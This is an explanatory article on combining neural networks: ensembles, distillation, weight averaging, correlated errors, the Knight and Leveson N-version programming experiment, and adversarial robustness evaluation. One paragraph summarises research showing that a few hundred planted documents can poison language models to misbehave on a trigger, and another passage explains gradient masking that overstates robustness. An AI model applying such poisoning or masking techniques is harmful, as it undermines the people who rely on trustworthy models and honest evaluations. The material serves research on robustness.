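# Knowledge sharing and ensembles among neural networks for robustness

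## How can several neural networks work together, and what should that protect against?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, or weights, which a training program sets from examples. Every network makes mistakes, some of which are unique to it. Engineers therefore often train several networks and have them work together, hoping that when one is wrong, the others will be right. The best-known arrangement is the ensemble, in which a fixed rule combines the outputs of several trained networks, called members, into one answer. The aim is robustness, which means keeping answers correct when inputs, training data or members change, whether by chance or deliberately.

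Combining neural networks is an older idea than deep learning. *Neural Network Ensembles* (Hansen and Salamon, 1990) showed that a group of similar networks could reduce the error that remained after careful tuning. Its keywords include "fault tolerant computing", a field in which engineers were already running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) quantified the disagreement among an ensemble's members and used it to estimate how well the ensemble would do on new data. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. In distillation, one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another network or of a whole ensemble. Hinton and his coauthors credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version.

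### Scores, probabilities and training

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes. Its last layer produces one number per class, the logit, and a higher logit means a stronger case for that class. The softmax formula turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A language model works the same way, except that its classes are tokens (words and pieces of words) and its input is the text so far.

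Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 1.41 if it shows a dog. Gradient descent computes how the loss on a small batch of examples would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands of times, each time with the next batch.

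A network is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A calibrated network is not necessarily useful. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the example of a language model that ignores the text and always reports how common each token is overall. Such a model is perfectly calibrated but close to useless.

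### Why two runs give two networks

Running the same training program twice on the same data yields two different networks. The program sets the initial weights at random, shuffles the examples, and usually alters them at random too, for instance by mirroring images. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) varied these sources of randomness one at a time, with 100 runs for each, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that much of the research in this field uses. Each source alone produced about as much variation between networks as all of them together. Changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced nearly as much. In one pair of networks that differed only by such a change, accuracy differed by ten percentage points after three passes through the data, though both ended near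 90%. Even with everything else held constant, low-level arithmetic on graphics processors can still vary from run to run, and *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that the weights then diverge within 100 training steps.

This instability is useful for ensembles. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, pairs of networks gave different answers on about 10.7% of the test images, and averaging the outputs of two networks raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points over the pair's mean accuracy.

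Random variation between training runs can improve results only so much, as Jordan (2023) shows in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*. Jordan repeated one CIFAR-10 training 60,000 times. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and some runs passed 95%, but the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points. The runs differed in which images they got wrong but hardly at all in overall quality. The same images also tended to be hard across runs. One was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs, and another in 60.7%. An ensemble of a thousand such networks would therefore give the first image's correct label roughly 36% of its votes, and an ensemble of ten thousand would do no better.

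### Four ways of sharing

The simplest method is to combine the networks' outputs at prediction time. Suppose one network assigns probabilities of 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog, while a second assigns 0.4 to cat and 0.6 to dog. Averaging the probabilities gives cat 0.65. Averaging the logits, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling, gives cat 0.71. A plain vote ends in a tie. Under any of these rules, every network has to run on every input, so using five networks takes about five times as much computation as using one.

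In distillation, networks share knowledge during training, when a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher network. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a label alone. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. In their speech recognition experiment, a single network classified 58.9% of short slices of speech correctly, and averaging ten networks raised this to 61.1%. One student trained on the averaged outputs of the ten reached 60.8%, while needing only as much computation to run as a single network.

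Weight averaging merges several networks into one by averaging each weight across them. If a connection has weight 0.2 in one network and 0.4 in another, it gets 0.3 in the merged network. This requires the networks to have identical architectures and weights that do the same job in the same position. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging those would mix unrelated numbers. The method therefore suits networks that share a starting point and differ only in their fine-tuning, the last stretch of training on a particular task. *Model soups* (2022) found that averaging several fine-tuned networks often gives a better model than the usual practice of keeping only the best one. The merged network takes no more computation to run than one of the originals.

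Language models can also exchange messages. For example, three models might each solve an arithmetic problem, read the others' working and then answer again. One model's reply may expose an error in another's working, but if two models agree on a wrong answer, the third may switch to it. Models can also exchange pieces of work as well as arguments. In *Diversity over Scale* (2026), five language models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters each, all contribute improvements to one shared computer program.

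### Four dangers

The mildest danger is ordinary error, in which a network is wrong even though the input resembles the training data and nobody is interfering. Combining networks helps to the extent that they make mistakes on different inputs.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network trained on and the data it meets in use. For example, a classifier trained on clear daytime photographs may be used in a camera that has to work in fog. If all the members of an ensemble learned from the same photographs, none of them has been trained on fog. Some training runs also produce substantially better networks than others under distribution shift, whereas Jordan found that repeated runs hardly differ in quality without it. Relying on a single network is therefore riskier than one would expect from its test score.

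An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong. The change to a picture can be too small for a person to notice. The attacker searches for inputs that cause errors, so the failures are not random. An attacker facing an ensemble will search for inputs on which enough members fail together to make the ensemble wrong.

The last danger lies inside the system, in poisoned training data or a faulty member. Poisoning means planting examples in the training data so that the finished network misbehaves, often only when a chosen trigger appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that just 250 malicious documents compromised language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, to a similar degree. The largest models were not protected by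 having been trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The effect on a group depends on where the poison enters. If someone corrupts one member of a panel of five, the four sound members can outvote it, but documents planted in public web text can reach every member trained on that text.

### The attack setting

Claims about resistance to adversarial examples mean little unless we know what the attacker may do. Image files store the brightness of each colour in each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The standard limit for CIFAR-10, written as 8/255, lets the attacker change all of these numbers at once by up to 8 each, about 3% of the range. An adversarial example is then any misclassified image within this limit of a correctly classified original. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a specified attack.

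A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, so they must either query the network and study its answers, or build the adversarial example against a substitute network and rely on transfer, the tendency of an example made for one network to fool another. The main white-box attack is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back within the limit if a change takes it outside.

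The same procedure serves for defence. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, looks for weights θ that keep the loss L low even after the worst permitted change δ to each image x with label y:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

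Here S is the set of permitted changes. In practice, the program attacks each batch of training images with projected gradient descent, then trains the network on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under their strongest white-box attack.

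In one of their comparisons, a seven-step white-box attack left the network with 50.0% accuracy. The same attack, computed on an independently trained copy and then transferred, left it with 64.2%. About three-fifths of the damage therefore carried over from one network to the other, which is a bad sign for an ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds.

Tests can easily overstate a network's robustness. In a simple case of gradient masking, a designer multiplies all of a network's logits by a large constant. No decision changes, but the top probability comes so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero. Projected gradient descent then fails, even though the images that the network misclassifies are as close as before. To catch such cases, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced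 AutoAttack, now the standard test suite, which combines four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all of them fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third, FAB, is another white-box method, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that needs no gradients.

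Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published models. For all but two, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than ten percentage points. They present the suite as a minimum test. A defence can pass it and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of that defence.

Even the most robust models are much less accurate under attack than on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench at the 8/255 limit. The most robust model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the best undefended classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images.

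### Two baselines

Reports on ensembles often compare the group with its average member. This is fair when the members are repeated runs of one recipe because, as Jordan's experiment showed, no run is much better than the rest on familiar data. When the members differ in ability, the comparison overstates the benefit of using a group. The five language models in *Diversity over Scale* together produced programs 25.4% better than the average member's alone, but only 5.8% better than the best member's, and the 5.8% difference was not statistically significant. The first baseline is therefore the best single member, meaning the most accurate member used alone. A group that only matches this baseline can still be useful if nobody could have known beforehand which member was best.

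The second baseline is one larger network trained with the same total computation as the ensemble. For an ensemble of four networks with one billion parameters each, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' method gives two possible comparisons. One is a network of four billion parameters trained on the same data. The other uses the computation most efficiently, by training a network of two billion parameters on twice the data. Most of the language-model ensembles they tested did worse than the larger network, although the gap generally shrank as the models grew.

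When data is scarce, an ensemble can beat a larger single network. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained networks repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text. Extrapolating from their runs, they estimated that a single network's loss would level off at 3.43 as its size grew without limit. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks achieved a lower loss. The outcome also depends on how large the single network is allowed to be. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), ensembles win at large budgets when the single network's width is capped, but lose to the widest single network when that cap is raised sixteenfold and the ensemble is limited to 32 members.

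"Equal compute" can refer to training or to use. The difference matters for distillation and weight averaging, which require training several networks but running only one. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight networks into a single network of 300 million parameters, an eighth of the ensemble's size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single network of that size.

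## Why can a group be right more often than its members?

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic explanation in 1785, now called Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers. Suppose also that each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that whether one member is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Then the majority's chance of being right rises as the group gets larger (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty as the group grows without limit.

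If three members are each independently right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. There are three ways for exactly two to be right, each with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, which adds 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and its error rate is about half that of a single member. *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?* gives accuracies of 94.2% for five such members and 98.0% for nine. Weaker members gain less from voting, and nine who are each right 60% of the time reach only 73.3%. When members are right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. If three members are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time.

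The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers. In a very large group, the share of correct votes is close to each member's probability of being right, so if that probability is above one half, most votes are correct. When there are more than two possible answers, these figures are minimums, because the right answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

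The theorem also requires members of equal ability. Suppose one member is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, with independent errors. Their majority is right only 79.2% of the time, so the strong member would do better alone. A weighted vote could avoid this drop in accuracy by giving the strong member more weight than the other two combined, but the group would then always repeat that member's answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that larger groups can do worse than smaller ones when members differ in ability.

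### Averaging predictions

Networks usually output numbers or probabilities, which an ensemble can average. For squared error, the gain from averaging has an exact formula, and it doesn't depend on the members' being independent. Let M members make predictions f₁ to f_M of a true value y, and let f̄ be their average. Each member's error can be split into two parts, its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

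$$f_i - y = (f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$$

Now square both sides and take the mean over the members. The cross term drops out, because the members' distances from their own average add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. If the true value is 10 and three members predict 9, 12 and 15, their squared errors are 1, 4 and 25, with a mean of 10. The variance of the predictions around their mean of 12 is 6. The ensemble's squared error is 10 − 6 = 4, which is well below the members' average but above the best member's error of 1.

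The spread can't be negative, so the ensemble never does worse than its average member, and it does better whenever the members disagree. It can still do worse than its best member. To beat that member, the ensemble needs a spread larger than the gap between the average error and the best member's error. This is easy when the members are about equally good and hard when one is much better than the rest.

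The same result holds for class probabilities if we measure error with the Brier score, which is the sum over all classes of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the ideal one (1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest). *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that averaging the members' probabilities improves on their mean Brier score by exactly the variance of their predictions, summed over the classes. For example, suppose one network gives a cat picture probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, while another gives 0.4 and 0.6. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.72, with a mean of 0.37. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.65 and 0.35, which has a Brier score of 0.245. This is lower than the mean by 0.125, the summed variance. Cross-entropy has no equally simple formula, but the averaged prediction is still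 guaranteed to do no worse than the members do on average.

A majority vote is not guaranteed to be more accurate than the group's members. Kuncheva and colleagues found that when three members are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote can be right anywhere from 70% to 100% of the time, depending on how their errors overlap. On 100 questions, the three members make 60 errors in total. If no two errors fall on the same question, the majority is always right. If the errors fall in pairs on 30 questions, the majority is wrong on all 30, and the group is less accurate than any of its members.

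Krogh and Vedelsby concluded from the squared-error formula that the networks in an ensemble should disagree, provided that their individual errors do not grow as a result. In practice, disagreement and individual error tend to grow together. In one experiment, they trained five networks to reproduce a simple curve from 200 examples, and held back a different set of examples from each network to make them differ more. Holding back 40 examples from each network left the ensemble's error the same as holding back none. In other set-ups, the error went up or down. The extra disagreement helps only if it outweighs what each network loses by learning from less data.

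### The cost of correlated errors

How much does a group gain from adding members? Suppose that each member's prediction is the truth plus an error that averages zero, with variance s², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by M². There are M variances of s² and M(M−1) covariances of ρs², which gives

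$$\frac{M s^2 + M(M-1)\rho s^2}{M^2} = \rho s^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)s^2}{M}$$

Adding members shrinks only the term on the right. With a correlation of 0.4, the error variance is s² for one member and 0.52s² for the average of five, and it stays above 0.4s² however many members are added. Any average bias among the members, such as a tendency to guess too high, adds further error that averaging doesn't reduce.

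A more intuitive way to express the same thing is to ask how many independent members would give an average with the same variance. For k votes, with φ the average correlation between two members' right-or-wrong records, the answer is the effective number of votes:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

This number stays below 1/φ however large k becomes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 on a panel of language models. At that correlation, nine votes carry the information of about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number would carry the information of 2.6.

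The effective number of votes describes the variance of an average. Putting it into Condorcet's formula does not reliably give the majority's accuracy, because groups with the same effective number can differ greatly in how often their majority is right.

### When every member is wrong

If every member gives a wrong answer to a question, a rule that picks one of their answers must also be wrong. Let β be the joint failure rate, the share of questions on which all the members are wrong. Neither a majority vote nor a router, a program that decides which member should answer each question, can then be right more than 1−β of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies this ceiling to 67 language models and credits the idea to older work on combining classifiers. The ceiling also limits the gain over the best single member to that member's error rate minus β. If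 the best member is wrong on 20% of questions and all the members are wrong together on 5%, choosing among their answers can gain at most 15 percentage points.

The ceiling is useful because we can estimate it before building the ensemble. We test every member on the same questions with known answers and count the questions that all of them get wrong.

A rule that can produce an answer no member gave, such as averaging probabilities, can be right even when every member is wrong. Suppose one network gives a dog picture 0.50 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.05 for truck, and another gives 0.05 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.50 for truck. The first network picks cat and the second picks truck, but dog has the highest average, so the ensemble is right.

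The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that votes are statistically independent just because voters don't influence one another. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, so if a witness lied convincingly, many jurors will be wrong for the same reason. Networks trained separately on the same photographs can likewise make the same mistakes.

Suppose a common cause makes every member fail on 5% of inputs, and the members err independently on the other 95%. A member that is right on 80% of all inputs must then be right on 84.2% of the inputs without the common cause. A majority vote of three such members is right on 93.3% of those inputs, or 88.6% of all inputs.

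| Members | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, 5% shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 88.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 92.1% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| no limit | 100% | 95.0% |

With three members, the shared failures raise the error rate by only one percentage point, which a test on a few hundred inputs could easily miss. With nine members, the error rate is nearly three times what it would be if their errors were independent. In the three-member group, all members fail together on 5.4% of inputs, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. The group will still get most of those inputs wrong however many members are added.

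Inputs that are hard for every member can also limit a vote's accuracy, even when some members get them right. Suppose each member is right 40% of the time on a hard tenth of the inputs and 84.4% of the time on the rest, which again makes 80% overall. In a large enough group, some member will almost always be right, so β approaches zero. But as the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong on the hard inputs. The vote's overall accuracy peaks at about 92.2% with eleven members, then declines towards 90%. In Jordan's repeated training runs, most of the networks got one such image wrong.

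### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

Researchers often describe a group by the average correlation between pairs of members, but this average doesn't determine β, as three of the cases listed by Kuncheva and colleagues show. In each case, three members answer ten questions and each gets six right. Any two members are both right on four questions and both wrong on two, so every pairwise correlation is about 0.17 and the effective number of votes is always 2.25.

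| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Exactly two right | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Exactly one right | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| All three wrong | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority right | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| At least one right | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The joint failure rate is 20% in case A, 10% in case B and zero in case C. The majority vote does best in case A, where joint failures are most common. Once two members are wrong, the vote is lost, so a third error on the same question does no further harm. In case C, some member always has the right answer, but the other two often outvote it. A perfect router would do best in case C because it would always pick that member.

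The general reason is that accuracies and pairwise correlations are too few to determine the probability of every pattern of right and wrong answers in a group of three or more. Two members have four possible patterns, whose probabilities add up to one, so three numbers, the two accuracies and one correlation, describe them completely. Three members have eight patterns and need seven numbers, but three accuracies and three correlations supply only six. Ten members need 1,023 numbers, and their accuracies and correlations supply only 55.

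The only reliable way to find β is to count the questions that every member gets wrong. The usual statistical model for estimating it is a Gaussian copula, in which each member has a hidden, normally distributed score on each question and fails when that score falls below a threshold. Chen proves that a simple version of this model, fitted to the average correlation, goes badly wrong when members share a common cause of failure. Its estimate of β is exact for two members but falls towards zero as more join, while the true rate can't fall below the share of inputs on which the common cause operates.

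### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The first strong evidence that separately made systems fail together came from ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority result. Proponents hoped that voting would make the system far more reliable than any one version. Airbus was already using a related method in the slat and flap controls of the A310, where two separately written programs checked each other. Reliability calculations generally assumed that the versions failed independently.

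John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and published their full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

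Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Having the same teacher or course could not explain this, because the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities.

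About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. Several others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees at the chosen point. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on every input that the second did.

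The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested only their own "casual programming process", and that stricter methods and better testing would have eliminated most of the faults. They pointed to their own study of six programs in six languages, in which the 82 faults they removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

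In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because programs can fail on the same input through different mistakes. Some of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults in unrelated parts of the code. Their critics had not tested statistically whether failures were independent. The strongest reply came from another experiment, led by David Eckhardt of NASA and reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It used twenty programs from four universities, written with methods close to those the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part. It also found that failures were not independent.

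Voting nevertheless helped a great deal. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on average on 0.07% of inputs, and a majority of three on 0.004%, about one seventeenth as often. If the programs had failed independently, a majority would have failed on only about 0.0001%, given their individual failure rates. Knight and Leveson's objection was to relying on N-version programming for extreme reliability, such as the one failure per billion flight hours expected of critical aircraft systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for failures that rare.

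### The same test for AI programmers

Language models can now write the separate versions cheaply, which has revived interest in the idea. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to AI coding agents, varying the agent, the model and the programming language. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

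Using different programming languages did not prevent shared mistakes. Ron and colleagues could compare failures for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and 81 of these pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the faults concerned two of the fifteen conditions, both of which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

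Majority voting among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the single-program mean. The worst group of three failed only 419 times. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so no vote could beat the best single program. Voting helped here by protecting against choosing a bad program by accident.

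On a wider range of tasks, the gain was smaller. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. Voting among five programs raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, that share fell below 30%.

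## How are networks combined into one predictor, and what does it cost?

An ensemble gains only where its members make different mistakes, so its designer must first decide how the members will differ. Changing only the random numbers used in training is often enough. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) made this the standard method, known as a deep ensemble. Several networks of the same architecture, five by default, start from different random weights and train on the whole dataset, each in its own random order. The ensemble then averages their probabilities. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, but the networks never interact, so five machines can train them all in the time one machine takes to train one.

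Bagging, an older method, trains each member on different data. It builds each member's training set by drawing N times at random, with replacement, from a dataset of N examples. The chance that a particular example is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)^N, which for large N is close to 1/e, or 37%, so each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Leaving out the rest makes sense for models that would otherwise be identical, but neural networks differ anyway, and bagging made the ensemble worse in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiments.

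Members can also differ in architecture, training settings or the kind of input they receive. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) split a set of photographs into two parts and treated each as a separate kind of input. One kind of network was trained on 95% of the images and the other on 5%. In groups of two, a pair of strong networks did better than one of each kind, but from four members upwards, mixed groups did better. At test time, the mixed groups had the advantage of receiving two different pictures of the same class, while the uniform groups received one. As a rule of thumb, Burenko and Vetrov make the number of members of each kind inversely proportional to that kind's loss on held-out data. With losses of 0.5 and 1.0, a group of nine would have six of the better kind and three of the worse.

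### Why some networks differ more than others

We can think of a network's weights as a location in a landscape and its loss as the height of the ground there. Training moves downhill and stops in a low region, or basin. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that networks with different random starts end up in different basins. Their weights had almost nothing in common, and their predictions differed far more than those of checkpoints saved during a single run. A straight line between two of these networks crosses high ground, but the loss stays low along some curved routes.

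Fine-tuning from a shared pretrained network removes much of this variety. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared pairs of fine-tuned networks with pairs trained from scratch. On one set of photographs, the weights of two fine-tuned networks were 193 apart, versus 815 for two trained from scratch. The fine-tuned pairs made similar mistakes, and accuracy did not drop anywhere on the straight line between their weights.

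This closeness depends on how much training the networks share before they separate. Networks trained from scratch had a barrier between them even when they began with the same random weights. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes a finding by Frankle and colleagues that copies of a network that separate after a certain point early in training stay connected by a straight low-loss path.

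In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy an ensemble loses when its networks vary less because they start from the same pretrained network. They fine-tuned ensembles of five networks, either all from one pretrained network or each from a separately pretrained one. On SUN-397, a collection of scene photographs, accuracy was 62.2% with one pretrained network and 64.7% with five. On CIFAR-10 the gap was only 0.17 percentage points. Closing the gap would mean pretraining five times, which usually takes far more compute than fine-tuning. Downloading several pretrained networks avoids that extra compute, and *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) recommends this approach when data for the new task are scarce.

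### Four rules, three answers

An ensemble needs a rule for combining its members' outputs into one answer. Suppose three networks classify the same picture. Network A assigns almost all of its probability to "cat", while B and C each give "dog" the highest probability and "truck" nearly as much.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | cat |
| Network B | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.41 | dog |
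| Network C | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.40 | dog |
| Average of probabilities | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 | cat |
| Average of logits | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.41 | truck |
| Majority vote | 1 vote | 2 votes | 0 votes | dog |
| Weighted vote (A counts 3, B and C count 1) | 3 | 2 | 0 | cat |

The majority vote doesn't account for confidence, so B and C win two to one. With averaged probabilities, A's high confidence outweighs the low confidence of B and C. Averaging logits amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so a single value near zero can almost rule out a class. A's 0.01 rules out dog, the low values from B and C hold back cat, and truck wins although no network ranked it first. The weighted vote follows A because A's weight exceeds the other two combined. When two of three members agree and the weights don't tie, a weighted vote can only match the majority or follow the third member, so weights become more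 useful in larger groups.

If a prediction can win with less than half of the votes, the rule is plurality voting, though *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench* (2020) notes that people often confuse it with majority voting.

Averaging logits has a mathematical advantage. The squared-error formula for the gain from averaging has an exact counterpart for cross-entropy, but only under this rule, as *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) explains. Let g_c be the geometric mean of the M members' probabilities for class c, and let Z be the sum of these means over all classes. The ensemble gives the correct class y a probability of g_y/Z, so its loss is

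$$-\log\frac{g_y}{Z} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \left(-\log p_i(y)\right) - \log\frac{1}{Z}$$

The first term on the right is the members' average loss, and the second is the gain from combining them. Z equals 1 when all members give identical probabilities and is smaller otherwise, so the gain is never negative. In the example, Z is 0.59, and the ensemble's loss is 0.52 below the members' average whichever class is correct. The ensemble can still have a higher loss than its best member. If the picture shows a dog, the ensemble's loss is 1.49, while C's is 0.67.

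The choice of combining rule matters most when members differ in kind or in confidence. Burenko and Vetrov combined sound-only and picture-only networks on a dataset of video clips, and averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight. Averaging raw probabilities gave the lowest accuracy. Averaging probabilities after calibrating each network with temperature scaling, which divides all its logits by one constant, gave accuracy in between.

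Whether averaging logits or averaging probabilities gave better calibration depended on the networks being combined. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a predictor's confidence and its accuracy. For a pair of equally strong image networks, it was 0.024 with averaged logits and 0.121 with averaged probabilities. For an audio network paired with a video network trained on a third of the clips, it was 0.260 with averaged logits and 0.128 with averaged probabilities.

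Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging their probabilities can change which class the ensemble predicts, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out. Applying it to the average changes only the confidence.

When the members are similar, all the rules for combining them give nearly the same result. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) found no clear difference in accuracy between the rules on familiar data. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, 2026) compared four rules on six networks of different architectures that sort brain scans into four classes. The rules scored between 95.44% and 95.75%, and the best single network scored 95.56%. All six networks misclassified the same 52 of 1,600 images, so no rule that picks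 one of their answers could have exceeded 96.75%.

The highest score in that test came from stacking, in which a small extra model learns from examples how to combine the members' outputs. When Asare trained the extra model on part of the test collection and tested it on the rest, accuracy rose to 97.50%, above the highest possible score for any rule that picks one member's answer. However, the extra model had learned how the test collection differed from the training collection, using labelled examples that a hospital would not normally have. When trained on the ordinary validation data instead, it did not significantly outperform the best network.

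### Cheaper ensembles

Several methods are designed to provide an ensemble's benefit with less computation or memory than several full networks need. They differ in how much they reduce training computation, memory for weights, and computation per prediction.

Snapshot ensembles reduce the training needed to build an ensemble. They train one network, save a copy, raise the learning rate (the size of each training step) to move the network away from that solution, then lower it again and save another copy. Each cycle can be shorter than a full training run, but every saved copy still has to run on every input. The method needs careful tuning with pretrained networks. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that small steps produced near-identical copies, while large steps moved the network out of the pretrained basin and made each new copy worse. Their variant, StarSSE, starts every later copy from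 the first fine-tuned network so that the copies don't drift further away with each cycle. On SUN-397 it reached 64.2%, closing most of the gap between one pretrained network and five.

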